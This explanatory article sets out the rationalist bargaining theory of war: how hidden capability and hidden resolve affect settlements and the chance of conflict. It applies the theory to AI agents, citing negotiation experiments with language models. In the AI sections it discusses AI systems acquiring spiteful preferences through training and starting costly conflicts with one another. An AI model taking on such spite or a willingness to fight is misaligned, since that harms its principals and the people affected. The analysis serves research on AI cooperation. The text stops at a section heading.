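# Uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about resolve among AI agents

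## What are capability and resolve, and how does each shape a bargain?

Capability and resolve are terms from the study of war and bargaining. An agent's capability is whatever determines its chance of winning a conflict, and its resolve is its willingness to accept the losses that fighting brings. Political scientists use the two ideas to explain why states fight when both would have gained from a settlement. Each government may misjudge how strong its opponent is, or how much that opponent will suffer to get its way. AI safety researchers have since applied this theory to disputes where one or both parties are AI systems.

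The theory applies to any costly conflict, military or not, that leaves both sides worse off than some settlement open to them. Legal scholars use very similar models for lawsuits that could have been settled out of court.

### The bargaining model

Fearon (1995) used the standard model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to ask why rational opponents fight. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so they could avoid those losses by agreeing on a division beforehand.

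Two agents, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. A settlement x gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. Either agent can refuse to settle and force a conflict, and the winner takes the whole prize. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, conflict reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB. On average, conflict is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

These two figures are the agents' reservation values, meaning the worst settlement each prefers to conflict. A will accept any share above p − cA. B wants to keep more than 1 − p − cB, so it will concede at most p + cB to A. The settlements between p − cA and p + cB, which both agents prefer to conflict, form the bargaining range.

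Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a conflict and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Conflict is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will accept no less than 0.5, B will concede up to 0.7, and both prefer any division between those points to fighting. The range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. In Fearon's own example, two players divide $100. Each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

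As long as conflict costs something, there is a range of bargains that both agents prefer to conflict, given three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. First, there is one true probability p that a given agent would win, even if the agents estimate it differently. Second, neither agent enjoys gambling for its own sake. Third, the prize is divisible, or the agents can make up the difference with side payments.

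### What news about each does to the range

The probability p, which reflects capability, appears in both reservation values, while each cost, which reflects resolve, appears in only one. The table starts from the worked example and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Least A accepts (p − cA) | Most B concedes (p + cB) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.6, both costs 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
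| B turns out stronger: p = 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| B turns out more resolved: cB = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A turns out more resolved: cA = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

News about capability shifts both ends of the bargaining range by the same amount, so its width doesn't change. News about one side's resolve moves only one end, which narrows the range if that side is more resolved than expected and widens it if that side is less resolved.

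In the two middle rows, a stronger B and a more resolved B look the same to A, because both refuse to concede more than 0.65. They differ in how much a conflict is worth to A. Suppose A demands 0.7 and B fights. If B is more resolved but no stronger, the conflict is worth 0.5 to A, as A expected. If B is stronger, it is worth only 0.45. Theorists therefore say that hidden resolve creates private values and hidden capability creates interdependent values, a distinction that matters a great deal for whether peace is achievable at all.

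Resolve depends on the cost of conflict and the value of the stakes, which the model combines into one number. If conflict costs an agent c and the prize is worth v to it, in the same unit, then conflict is worth pv − c. Dividing by v, so that the prize counts as 1 again, gives p − c/v. The model's cA and cB are these ratios of c to v, and a lower ratio means greater resolve. An agent that would lose $10 fighting over a $100 prize has a ratio of 0.1. The ratio doubles if the loss doubles or if the prize is worth only $50 to the agent. An opponent who sees only which offers the agent accepts cannot tell a higher cost from a lower value, and doesn't need to in order to strike a deal. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from each other therefore have high costs in the model, even if a war would do hardly any damage. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay,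 2011) uses the same step to treat uncertainty about how much an opponent cares about the stakes as uncertainty about its relative cost.

### What the terms cover for AI agents

For an AI agent, capability includes its skill at the contest, the computing power it can use and the number of copies of itself it can run. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI. Goldstein equates power with p, the probability of victory, and expects an AI's power to grow as developers add data and computing power. Because p depends on both agents, tests of a single system measure it poorly. Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of exam questions answered correctly into a percentage chance of victory.

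Resolve covers the agent's goals, its patience and its tolerance of loss. An agent that can restart from a backup may care little about losing one running copy. An agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present can wait out a long dispute. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) discuss how AI systems might acquire preferences that make them unusually willing to fight. A spiteful agent, for example, values its opponent's losses, which offsets part of its own costs and so lowers its ratio. Clifton et al. suggest that training could favour spite if it selected agents for their score relative to rivals, because an agent can improve its relative score by lowering a rival's.

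Capability and resolve can also come from different places. Many AI agents bargain on behalf of a person or a firm, their principal. The agent brings its own abilities, while the value of the stakes and the tolerance for loss belong to the principal. (The agent may be unsure what its principal wants, which is a separate difficulty.)

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates this division. The company ran a week-long classified market in which Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. In two of the four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus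 buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave those instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their own valuations, which they had stated as higher asking prices in their interviews.

Other experiments have the same structure. In *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 test of language models haggling over a house, the researchers told the buyer's agent in its prompt its target price, its absolute limit of $235,000 and how badly the family needed to move. The paper reports that results still depended on the model. GPT-4.1-nano, as seller, often captured the whole surplus, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a position of advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the experimenters fixed the buyer's budget, and larger Qwen models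 got better deals than smaller ones as both buyer and seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) holds the principal's objective constant to measure only the agent's competence. It checks, among other things, whether agents accept terms worse than no deal. An agent that did so would not be acting on its principal's reservation value, so even a principal's well-founded resolve can fail to affect the agent's bargaining.

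These experiments, however, measure bargaining skill rather than capability in the strict sense, which is the chance of winning a conflict. Bargaining skill determines where a deal falls within the range, while capability helps determine where the range lies. A strong model may well have both, but the agents in these markets had no option to fight, so the experiments don't test whether the two go together.

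### Where the line blurs

Some facts about an agent affect both its capability and its resolve. An agent with many spare copies is more likely to win, and it also loses less when one of them goes down. Resolve can also add to capability, and in a contest of endurance it is a large part of it. Fearon lists a population's willingness to carry on a long war among the things that affect who wins.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models the overlap between capability and resolve with a single parameter, λ, between 0 and 1. One agent has a hidden strength s. Part of it, λs, adds to that agent's chance of winning, and the rest, (1 − λ)s, reduces its costs. The strength is pure capability when λ is 1, and works only through the agent's own costs, as resolve does, when λ is 0. In the worked example, a hidden strength of 0.05 raises B's value for conflict from 0.30 to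 0.35 whatever λ is. A's value for conflict falls to 0.45 when λ is 1 and to 0.475 when λ is one half, and does not change when λ is 0. So when a fact could count as either capability or resolve, the useful question is how much it changes the other side's value for conflict.

Both agents can also share a cost. In Goldstein's version of the model, fighting destroys a share d of the prize, so conflict is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If both learn that conflict would be more destructive than they had thought, its value falls for each of them and the bargaining range widens at both ends. The rule that resolve moves only one end therefore holds only for costs specific to one agent.

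An opponent may also hide its goals, which are distinct from its strength and resolve. In the basic model, each side knows that the other wants more of the prize. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* examines the case in which one side does not know which policy the other likes best. Standard results then fail. War may be impossible to avoid, but talk alone can sometimes bring about peace. Uncertainty about goals could matter a good deal with AI systems whose goals nobody specified exactly.

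### Three situations that the word "uncertainty" hides

To say that agents are uncertain about p can describe quite different predicaments.

Private information is something one agent knows and the other does not. Theorists represent it by giving each agent a set of possible types, such as strong and weak, or resolved and unresolved. Each agent knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to its opponent's. Most models, including Fey and Ramsay's, also assume a common prior, meaning that both agents start with the same probabilities over types and their beliefs differ only because of what they have since learned.

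Both agents may also be uncertain about p. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and neither agent has any further information. Both then expect 0.6, and if they care only about averages, the bargaining range is the same as before, from 0.5 to 0.7, so their uncertainty doesn't obstruct a deal. Two newly built AI systems that have never met in a contest might be in this position. Gibilisco and colleagues find that peace prevails in their model when learning about one's own strength isn't worth the resources it takes, since information then stays symmetric. They also find that this shared ignorance is fragile. A proposer facing an uninformed opponent will offer it just enough to make it indifferent between accepting and fighting, and an indifferent agent has the most to gain from secretly finding out how strong it is.

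Two agents may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they started from different priors or reason differently. Fearon does not count this as a fully rational cause of war. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with identical information should hold identical beliefs, and he attributes such disagreements to bounded rationality: the problem is complicated, and some analysts handle it better than others. Goldstein takes the possibility more seriously for AI, because people and AI systems may analyse data with very different tools, which can lead them to different forecasts. He concedes that the difficulty of predicting victory does not by itself create disagreement, since both may find it hard in the same way. If each side overestimates its own chances, the result is mutual optimism, in which their estimated probabilities of victory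 add up to more than one.

An agent could in principle reveal its private information, but if no agent knows the fact in question, there is nothing to reveal. Agents with different priors may reveal everything they know and still disagree.

### Why private information alone does not cause conflict

In the example of A and B, p is 0.6 and both know it, and A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight. If A knows that B's cost is 0.1, it demands just under 0.7 and B accepts. If B's cost is hidden, it could be 0.1, in which case B is soft and will concede up to 0.7, or 0.02, in which case B is tough and will concede only up to 0.62. A can safely demand 0.62, or it can demand 0.7, which a soft B accepts but a tough B fights, leaving A with 0.5. If A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B is soft, demanding 0.7 gives A 0.65 on average, compared with 0.62 for the safe demand. A therefore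 rationally takes the risk, and one time in four the result is a conflict that neither side wanted. In this example, demanding 0.7 is better for A on average whenever the chance that B is soft exceeds 60 per cent.

Fearon proves a general version of this for uncertainty about costs. He uses it to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had traced wars to disagreement about relative strength. In this case, the two sides agree completely about strength but still fight.

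But this explanation is incomplete. Fearon's main contribution is to show that private information leads to conflict only when there is also an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, A could ask B whether it is tough, and an honest answer would spare both of them the conflict. But a soft B would also say it was tough, because both types want the smaller demand, so A learns nothing from the answer. Fearon shows that when B can say anything without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B announces (leaving aside equilibria in which A picks its demand at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

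In his historical cases, the incentive works in two directions. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warnings were true, but German leaders gave them little weight because a bluff would have sounded the same. Their foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

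Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan had reason to conceal its strength. Russian leaders were nearly sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew the quality of its own reformed army. It might have won concessions by sharing what it knew, but Russia had no reason to believe mere assertions, and explaining how it meant to win would have made Japan less likely to win. Fearon calls it plausible that the wish to hide military secrets causes disagreement about strength, but says that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

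An agent can make its claims about capability or resolve credible through costly signals, which are acts that a weaker or less resolved agent would not find worthwhile, such as mobilising troops. Many of these signals work because they raise the danger of war, so it would be better to be believed without them.

### From states to AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applied Fearon's analysis to advanced AI two years before Clifton's post with Martin and DiGiovanni. It repeats an example of how capable agents might avoid war. Two countries want the same indivisible territory. If both trust a simulator in which one of them wins a share p of simulated wars, they can let a single simulated war decide who gets the territory, and both avoid the losses of a real one. But they must agree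 on p, and the simulator needs data about both armies, which each side has the familiar reasons to supply selectively.

The 2022 post asks when artificial general intelligences, or AGIs, would end up in a conflict that is costly by their own standards, meaning that some other outcome would have suited all of them better. For agents that maximise expected utility, it lists three main causes:

- private information about willingness or ability to fight, with no incentive (or no means) to disclose it;
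- an inability to make credible commitments, as when a rising power cannot promise to stay moderate once it is strong;
- miscoordination, as when two agents each bind themselves in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

An appendix adds some rarer cases, such as a prize that the agents can neither divide nor allocate by lottery. Separately, Clifton and colleagues consider agents who lose nothing by fighting, for example because they are purely spiteful, and judge such extremes unlikely. Uncertainty about capability and resolve falls under private information. Agents with no private information could still fight if they couldn't trust each other's promises.

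Fearon writes of incentives to misrepresent, while Clifton and colleagues write of incentives not to disclose. The difference matters because states can do little more than make claims about themselves, whereas an AI system might be able to prove things, for instance by letting an opponent inspect a copy of it. Such verifiable disclosure would leave no room for bluffing. Sometimes being able to disclose is enough to make agents do so. If the strongest type can prove its strength, it will. Others can then infer that a silent agent is not the strongest type, so the next strongest type discloses too, and so on down to the weakest.

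This unravelling can fail when proof of strength gives away something else. Clifton and colleagues imagine an agent with two pieces of private information, its military strength and the details of a secret weapon. Revealing both would let the opponent exploit the secret. They propose conditional disclosure, in which the agent reveals everything only if the opponent has bound itself not to use the secret, and the two then settle by a lottery at the true odds. Agents that can do this always have an efficient equilibrium, according to a result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that the post cites. If such agents still fail to disclose, it must be because disclosure is not feasible.

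The post suggests that early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that does so may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Very complex systems may have no compact description of their own willingness to fight, so an opponent could discover it only by running simulations of their behavior that take a lot of compute. Making commitments only somewhat more credible might even hurt, because it could embolden agents to make more threats and carry them out.

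## Which kind of private information makes peace harder to guarantee?

When B's resolve was hidden in the earlier example, conflict broke out because A made one demand that B could only accept or fight. Another procedure, such as exchanging counteroffers or letting a mediator name the terms, might have avoided this. Fey and Ramsay found that whether any procedure can rule out conflict depends on what the agents are hiding. A procedure can guarantee peace if they hide only their resolve, but none can if they hide their capability and conflict would do them little enough harm.

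### Checking every procedure at once

A crisis has no fixed rules about who proposes first, whether a mediator takes part, or whether an agent may attack straight after its offer fails. Changing these details can reverse a model's conclusions. In a standard model of alternating offers, for example, an agent cannot start a conflict in the round in which it makes a proposal. When theorists removed that restriction, they found peaceful outcomes that the original model had ruled out.

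Fey and Ramsay avoid choosing among the possible rules by using a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. Suppose an agent hands its bargaining over to an assistant, which asks only for the agent's type and then bargains as that type would have done. The agent gains nothing by lying, because a lie would only make the assistant follow another type's strategy, which the agent could have followed itself and had already decided against. So a simple procedure can reproduce the outcome of any complicated one. In the simple procedure, each agent reports its type, the reports determine the outcome, and no agent can do better by lying.

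In Fey and Ramsay's illustration, one country can challenge another, the second can give in or resist, and the first can then back down or fight. Each country's cost of war is either high or low, and only that country knows which. In equilibrium, the first country always challenges, the second resists only if its cost is low, and the first then fights only if its own cost is low. The same outcomes can be written as a table with four entries, one for each pair of costs the countries might report. If both report low costs, they go to war, and otherwise one of them gives way.

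The revelation principle is most useful for proving impossibility results. If no honest reporting scheme avoids conflict for every combination of types, then no other procedure does either, however many rounds of talks it allows.

Fey and Ramsay also require agreements to be voluntary. No court can hold a sovereign state to a bargain, so each side must be able to reject any settlement that looks worse to it than conflict, even after seeing the terms, which may reveal something about the opponent. Standard economic models of bargaining are less strict because they assume that contracts bind the people who sign them. Fey and Ramsay's problem is easier in another respect, because both agents know that some settlement would be better for both than conflict, whereas a buyer and a seller sometimes have no price that suits both.

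### Hidden resolve

Suppose both agents know the probability p that A would win, and each hides only its own cost of conflict. Whatever their costs, both can accept a settlement that gives A the share p and B the share 1 − p. Fighting would bring A an average of p minus its cost, so A cannot gain by refusing, and the same is true of B. An arbitrator could therefore always keep the peace just by announcing this division.

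For example, suppose p is known to be 0.5 and A's cost is known to be 0.1. B's cost is hidden and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.3. Conflict is then worth 0.4 to A and between 0.2 and 0.5 to B, so an even split satisfies both agents whatever B's cost is.

Now suppose A can make a single final offer instead. If it offers B a share y, B accepts when its cost is at least 0.5 − y, which happens with probability (y − 0.2)/0.3. A keeps 1 − y if B accepts and gets 0.4 on average if B fights. Its expected payoff is therefore

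(1 − y) × (y − 0.2)/0.3 + 0.4 × (0.5 − y)/0.3,

which is highest when y is 0.4. Every B with a cost below 0.1 refuses that offer, so conflict follows one time in three. A still prefers it to the even split, because it averages 0.533 instead of 0.5. B's average falls from 0.5 to 0.417, and fighting destroys the remaining 0.05.

A procedure that guarantees peace must ignore resolve. If it gave better terms to agents with more resolve, an agent with little resolve could pretend to have more and get those terms without risking conflict. Each agent must therefore expect the same settlement whatever its resolve. Fey and Ramsay show that if each side's cost of conflict could be as low as zero, each side's average share must equal its known probability of winning.

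Agents can therefore profit from resolve only where conflict is possible. Under the even split, every type of B gets 0.5. Under A's final offer, a B that loses 0.02 from conflict itself fights and gets 0.48 on average, while a B that would lose 0.2 accepts 0.4. The more resolved B does better, though both would have preferred the even split. Under any procedure, a more resolved agent expects at least as high a payoff as a less resolved one and faces at least as high a chance of conflict.

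In a 2007 draft of their paper, Fey and Ramsay concluded that scholars had overgeneralized Fearon's result about hidden costs. The result holds when one side makes a single final offer, but not under every bargaining procedure.

### Hidden capability

Before the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself resolutely, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Fey and Ramsay use the case to illustrate uncertainty about strength when resolve is not in question.

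To see why this is harder to settle, suppose each agent's cost is known to be 0.05, and A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0.3 to 0.7. B knows the true figure and A does not. The table compares this dispute with the one about resolve and shows the shares for A that both agents would prefer to conflict if they knew everything.

| What B hides | If B is the toughest or strongest type | If B is the softest or weakest type |
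|---|---|---|
| Resolve (p = 0.5, B's cost from 0 to 0.3) | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Capability (A's chance from 0.3 to 0.7, both costs 0.05) | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

An even split is always within the bargaining range when B hides its resolve, so the agents can settle without learning B's type. If B hides its capability instead, the whole range shifts with B's type, and no single division is within it for every type. The agents still know that a mutually acceptable settlement exists, but which one it is depends on B's capability, which only B knows.

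Fey and Ramsay prove that no procedure can guarantee peace if the agents' total costs fall below a certain threshold. They start by supposing that some procedure always ends in a settlement. An agent's strength then never affects its payoff, because strength matters only if the agents fight. Every type of A will choose whatever behavior brings the largest share on average, so all types of A must expect the same share. The same is true of B, and the two expected shares add up to 1.

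The strongest type of each agent must still prefer its share to conflict. Let qA be the chance of winning that the strongest type of A expects, averaged over all the opponents it might face, and let qB be the corresponding figure for the strongest type of B. A's share must be at least qA − cA, and B's at least qB − cB. Together these cannot exceed the whole prize, so

qA − cA + qB − cB ≤ 1, or cA + cB ≥ qA + qB − 1.

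The right-hand side of the inequality is the threshold. An agent may use the terms it is offered to revise its estimate before deciding, but these revisions cancel out on average, so the inequality still holds.

In the example, A has no private information and puts its chance of winning at 0.5, while the strongest type of B knows it would win with probability 0.7. Peace can be guaranteed only if the total cost of conflict is at least 0.5 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.2, and here it is only 0.1. A needs at least 0.45 to settle and the strongest B needs at least 0.65, which adds up to 1.10, more than the total of 1 they have to divide.

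If each agent's cost rises to 0.15, for a total of 0.3, A needs only 0.35 and the strongest B only 0.55. A fixed settlement that gives A 0.4 therefore keeps the peace. If A knew that B was at its weakest, it would fight, since conflict would then be worth 0.55 to it. But A doesn't know this, and it can't infer B's strength from terms that are the same for every B.

Even so, a single final offer by A can lead to conflict. At a total cost of 0.3, A's best demand is 0.55, and B responds by fighting one time in four, whereas a demand of 0.45 would be safe. With final offers, peace is certain only once total costs reach 0.4, which is the full width of the range of possible odds and twice the general threshold. Fey and Ramsay find the same two-to-one ratio whenever the odds are spread evenly over a range.

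### The strongest type

The difficulty comes from the strongest type of B, which won't settle for less than it expects to win by fighting. Any terms generous enough to satisfy it will also attract weaker types, who can claim to be strong at no risk. The procedure must therefore give every type of B as much as the strongest would accept. But A expects to fight an average B if talks fail, and that prospect is too attractive for A to concede so much.

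Hidden resolve cannot create this gap. Even the toughest possible A and B, for whom fighting itself does no harm, demand p and 1 − p, which add up to exactly the whole prize.

When both agents hide their strength, each can have good reason to expect victory. Suppose each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Evenly matched agents each win half the time, and a strong agent beats a weak one 70 per cent of the time. A strong agent that doesn't know its opponent's strength puts its chances of winning at 60 per cent. If both are strong, their estimates add up to 1.2, although neither has made a mistake. The threshold is again 0.2.

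The size of the threshold depends on what the agents think they might face. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) had earlier derived a similar result for agents unsure of each other's fighting potential. Its applications include lawsuits and elections. Sanchez-Pages's survey, *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information*, traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Spier on pretrial negotiations.

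Sanchez-Pages also reports Bester and Wärneryd's findings that the threshold rises with uncertainty about strength, but falls if either agent becomes more likely to be strong within the same range of possibilities. If A's chance in the example could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold would be 0.3 instead of 0.2. If A instead comes to expect strong opponents more often and lowers its average estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.1, because A has less to hope for from conflict. The threshold falls whichever agent was ahead to begin with, so the result supports neither side in the debate over whether a balance of power or an imbalance is better for peace.

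An outsider can close the gap by adding to the prize. With total costs of 0.1, a subsidy of 0.1 is enough to give A its 0.45 and the strongest B its 0.65. In general, the subsidy must cover the difference between the threshold and the total costs. Fey and Ramsay connect this to the argument that a dominant power can keep the international system peaceful if it is willing to pay. But the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize when conflict costs little and the possible strengths differ widely. Under fixed terms, the outsider must also pay it when B is weak.

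### Ways around the limit

*Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2009) shows that destroying part of the prize whenever an agent claims to be strong doesn't make peace easier to guarantee. The loss is meant to discourage weak agents from mimicking strong ones. But agents of every strength must still expect the same share from a procedure that never leads to conflict, and destroying part of the prize leaves less to satisfy the strongest.

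The threshold also depends on the agents' types being independent, meaning that an agent can't infer anything about its opponent's type from its own. In practice, an agent that expects to do well in a conflict often has reason to think its opponent would do badly. The 2009 paper studies such a case, where each agent knows only what conflict is worth to itself and every pair of values that adds up to less than the prize is equally likely. No voluntary procedure guarantees peace here either, because keeping every type honest and willing to settle would require handing out four thirds of the prize on average.

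The answer changes if agents can refuse to enter negotiations but cannot walk away once they have seen the result. Each agent tells a mediator what conflict is worth to it. If the two reports add up to less than the prize, each agent receives what it reported and the mediator keeps the rest. If they add up to the prize or more, at least one agent must have exaggerated, and the mediator fines both the full value of the prize. An agent that exaggerates gets a little more when it escapes the fine, but its average payoff falls. Honest agents never trigger the fine, so peace is certain. A similar scheme works even if the mediator gives the whole saving from avoiding conflict to an agent it favors, as long as it has the power to punish both.

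So agents fail to agree on the odds partly because they cannot commit to accepting a procedure's result before learning it. If they could, the limit would not apply in this case, even though each agent would still have private information.

The results also assume that reports are mere words. Verifiable disclosure would relax them.

### Guarantees and frequencies

A procedure that would keep the peace is of little use if the agents don't adopt it. In the dispute over hidden resolve, A earns more from a final offer than from an even split, so it will choose the final offer if it can set the rules. *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022) raises this as its main objection. When one side has all the bargaining power, the existence of a peaceful procedure doesn't guarantee its use, because that side may do better under a different one.

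*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) shows that when only one side has private information, the uninformed side can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This holds whether the private information is about resolve or capability. All types of the informed side that are certain to settle must receive the same terms, because otherwise some would imitate others to get a better deal. Longer talks therefore can't tailor the settlement to the informed side's type, so the uninformed side gains nothing from them. The result doesn't cover cases where the way an agent bargains changes the value of conflict, as a surprise attack would.

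Fey and Kenkel also found no statistically significant link between ultimatums and war in historical crises. They would expect this if states choose their procedures well, since different procedures can be equally good and carry the same risk. But noisy data could also hide a real link, so the finding supports their theory only weakly.

The guarantee available under hidden resolve is thus most useful when an arbitrator or an earlier agreement sets the rules. If the uninformed agent sets them, either kind of uncertainty can lead to conflict, sometimes equally often. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning, p, was 0.6 and B's cost was either 0.1 or 0.02. Suppose instead that B's cost is certainly 0.02 and that p is 0.6 against a strong B or 0.68 against a weak one. B will again concede at most 0.62 or 0.70, and fighting the B that concedes at most 0.62 is again worth 0.5 to A, so A faces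 the same gamble as before. In both cases, A risks conflict whenever it thinks the chance of the more accommodating B is above 60 per cent, and Leventoğlu's formulas for the two cases both give this figure.

With a wider range of types, hidden capability can be more dangerous than hidden resolve. In the example with B's cost spread from 0 to 0.3, the least that B would accept ranged evenly from 0.2 to 0.5. The same range arises if B's cost is fixed at zero and A's chance of winning varies evenly from 0.5 to 0.8, with A's own cost still 0.1. A's best final offer to B then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of conflict doubles from one in three to two in three. A offers less because some of the opponents that refuse are fairly weak, and A gains more from fighting a weak opponent.

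It also matters which agent has the private information. What an opponent will accept depends on the proposing agent's strength but not on its resolve, so of the two, only hidden strength complicates the offers that agent makes. Leventoğlu shows that a strong agent that sets the terms may deliberately make a demand that might be refused, since a weak agent would not find that risk worth taking.

Suppose that an agent has a 25 per cent chance of being strong, that being strong raises its chance of winning by 0.08, and that the two sides' costs of conflict total 0.12. If its uninformed opponent sets the terms, conflict occurs whenever the agent is strong, or 25 per cent of the time. If the informed agent sets the terms, a strong agent needs to accept only a 40 per cent risk of refusal to distinguish itself from a weak one. The overall chance of conflict is then 10 per cent.

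Wittman (2009), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of War*, also finds that wars are possible when both sides are jointly pessimistic, meaning that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1. In the example where A's chance is between 0.3 and 0.7, A's best final demand is 0.65 if conflict costs each agent 0.05. Suppose B knows that its own chance of winning is 0.45. B fights, because conflict is worth 0.40 to it and accepting would leave it with only 0.35. A put its own chance at 0.5, so the two estimates add up to 0.95. They still fight because A demanded too much, hoping that B was weaker than it was.

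Better information doesn't always reduce the risk of war. Fey's work on rational learning shows that an uncertain side can face a higher risk after observing several noisy signals about relative strength than if it had seen none. New information makes an agent less uncertain, but it also changes what the agent demands.

In the two-type version of hidden capability, an imperfect test can make conflict more likely. Suppose A thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that B is weak. A makes the safe demand, and conflict never occurs. Now suppose A runs a test that is equally likely to raise this estimate to 75 per cent or lower it to 35. If the estimate rises, A makes the risky demand, and a quarter of those demands end in conflict. The test therefore raises the overall risk from zero to one in eight. A test that revealed B's strength exactly would keep the risk at zero.

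All of these models allow only two outcomes, settlement or all-out conflict. In them, an agent that expects more from war never does worse in bargaining than one that expects less. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) shows that this pattern, one of the most regular in the theory, can fail when agents can also use measures in between, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for rebel groups. An agent with a higher private payoff from war may then get a worse settlement or face a lower probability of war.

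## How is each kind of uncertainty resolved once bargaining or fighting begins?

The models so far treat conflict as a single event that ends the dispute. Real opponents often keep talking while they fight, and each refused offer or lost battle changes what they believe about each other. In models of bargaining during a conflict, rapid offers can remove uncertainty about resolve with almost no fighting, but uncertainty about capability often takes real fighting to remove, however fast the offers come.

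### Bargaining while fighting

Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, studied a dispute in which A makes all the offers and only B knows how strong or how resolved B is. Each round has three steps:

1. A offers B a share of the prize.
2. B accepts, which ends the dispute, or fights. B may also refuse without fighting and leave A to decide whether to attack, but Powell assumes that every type of B would rather fight than live with the status quo, so B never does this.
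3. If they fight, either side may collapse, and the survivor takes everything. If neither collapses, A makes a new offer.

Fearon and Jin's *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021) limits B to two types, which makes it possible to trace a whole war. In the table's small example of the model, each side loses 0.01 per round of fighting, and A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong.

| | Weak B | Strong B |
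|---|---|---|
| A wins the round outright | 35% | 6% |
| B wins the round outright | 15% | 14% |
| Neither wins, and fighting can go on | 50% | 80% |
| Value to A of fighting to the end | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Value to B of fighting to the end | 0.28 | 0.65 |

A starts with a low offer and raises it each time B refuses and survives. Strong B holds out for 0.65. Weak B would like 0.65 too, but it has only an even chance of getting through each round, so it will take less now. If the offer of 0.65 is n rounds away, weak B is indifferent between waiting for it and accepting

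0.28 + 0.5ⁿ × (0.65 − 0.28),

which is what fighting is worth to it plus its chance of lasting n rounds times the extra it would then receive. Solving the model for these numbers gives offers of 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.47 and finally 0.65. Weak B accepts the opening offer about 35 per cent of the time. It can't accept every time, because a refusal would then prove that B was strong, A would jump straight to 0.65, and weak B would have done better to refuse.

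This is screening over time, and it works the same way for resolve. A less resolved B loses more in each round, just as a weaker B runs a greater risk of collapse, so both tend to settle earlier and on worse terms than a more resolved or stronger B would.

### Fast offers and hidden resolve

The two uncertainties are resolved differently when A can make offers quickly. In the earlier dispute over resolve, A gambled on a single final offer of 0.30. A soft B would accept it, but a tough B would fight because it needs 0.38.

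Suppose instead that A can make another offer before any fighting starts. If only a tough B refuses 0.30, A will respond to a refusal by offering 0.38, since that leaves it with 0.62 and fighting would bring only 0.5. A soft B expects this, so it refuses 0.30 as well and waits. If the delay lowers a soft B's payoff by 0.02, A can still get it to accept 0.36 at once. But as the time between offers shrinks, so does the loss from waiting, and A ends up offering about 0.38 to both types almost immediately.

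Economists call this result the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist selling a durable good can't keep the price high because customers who expect a price cut will wait for it. Some evidence suggests similar behavior in ordinary markets. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose until they met, and more patient buyers paid less.

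In Powell's model, A can make many offers before the first battle. When B hides only its costs, the chance of any battle approaches zero as the number of offers grows. Fearon and Jin let the fighting continue during bargaining and reach nearly the same conclusion. In their example, a war without negotiations would last a year on average. If A makes one offer a month and B refuses the first, the war lasts just under two months on average. With weekly offers it lasts about two weeks, and with daily offers no more than three days.

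### Fast offers and hidden capability

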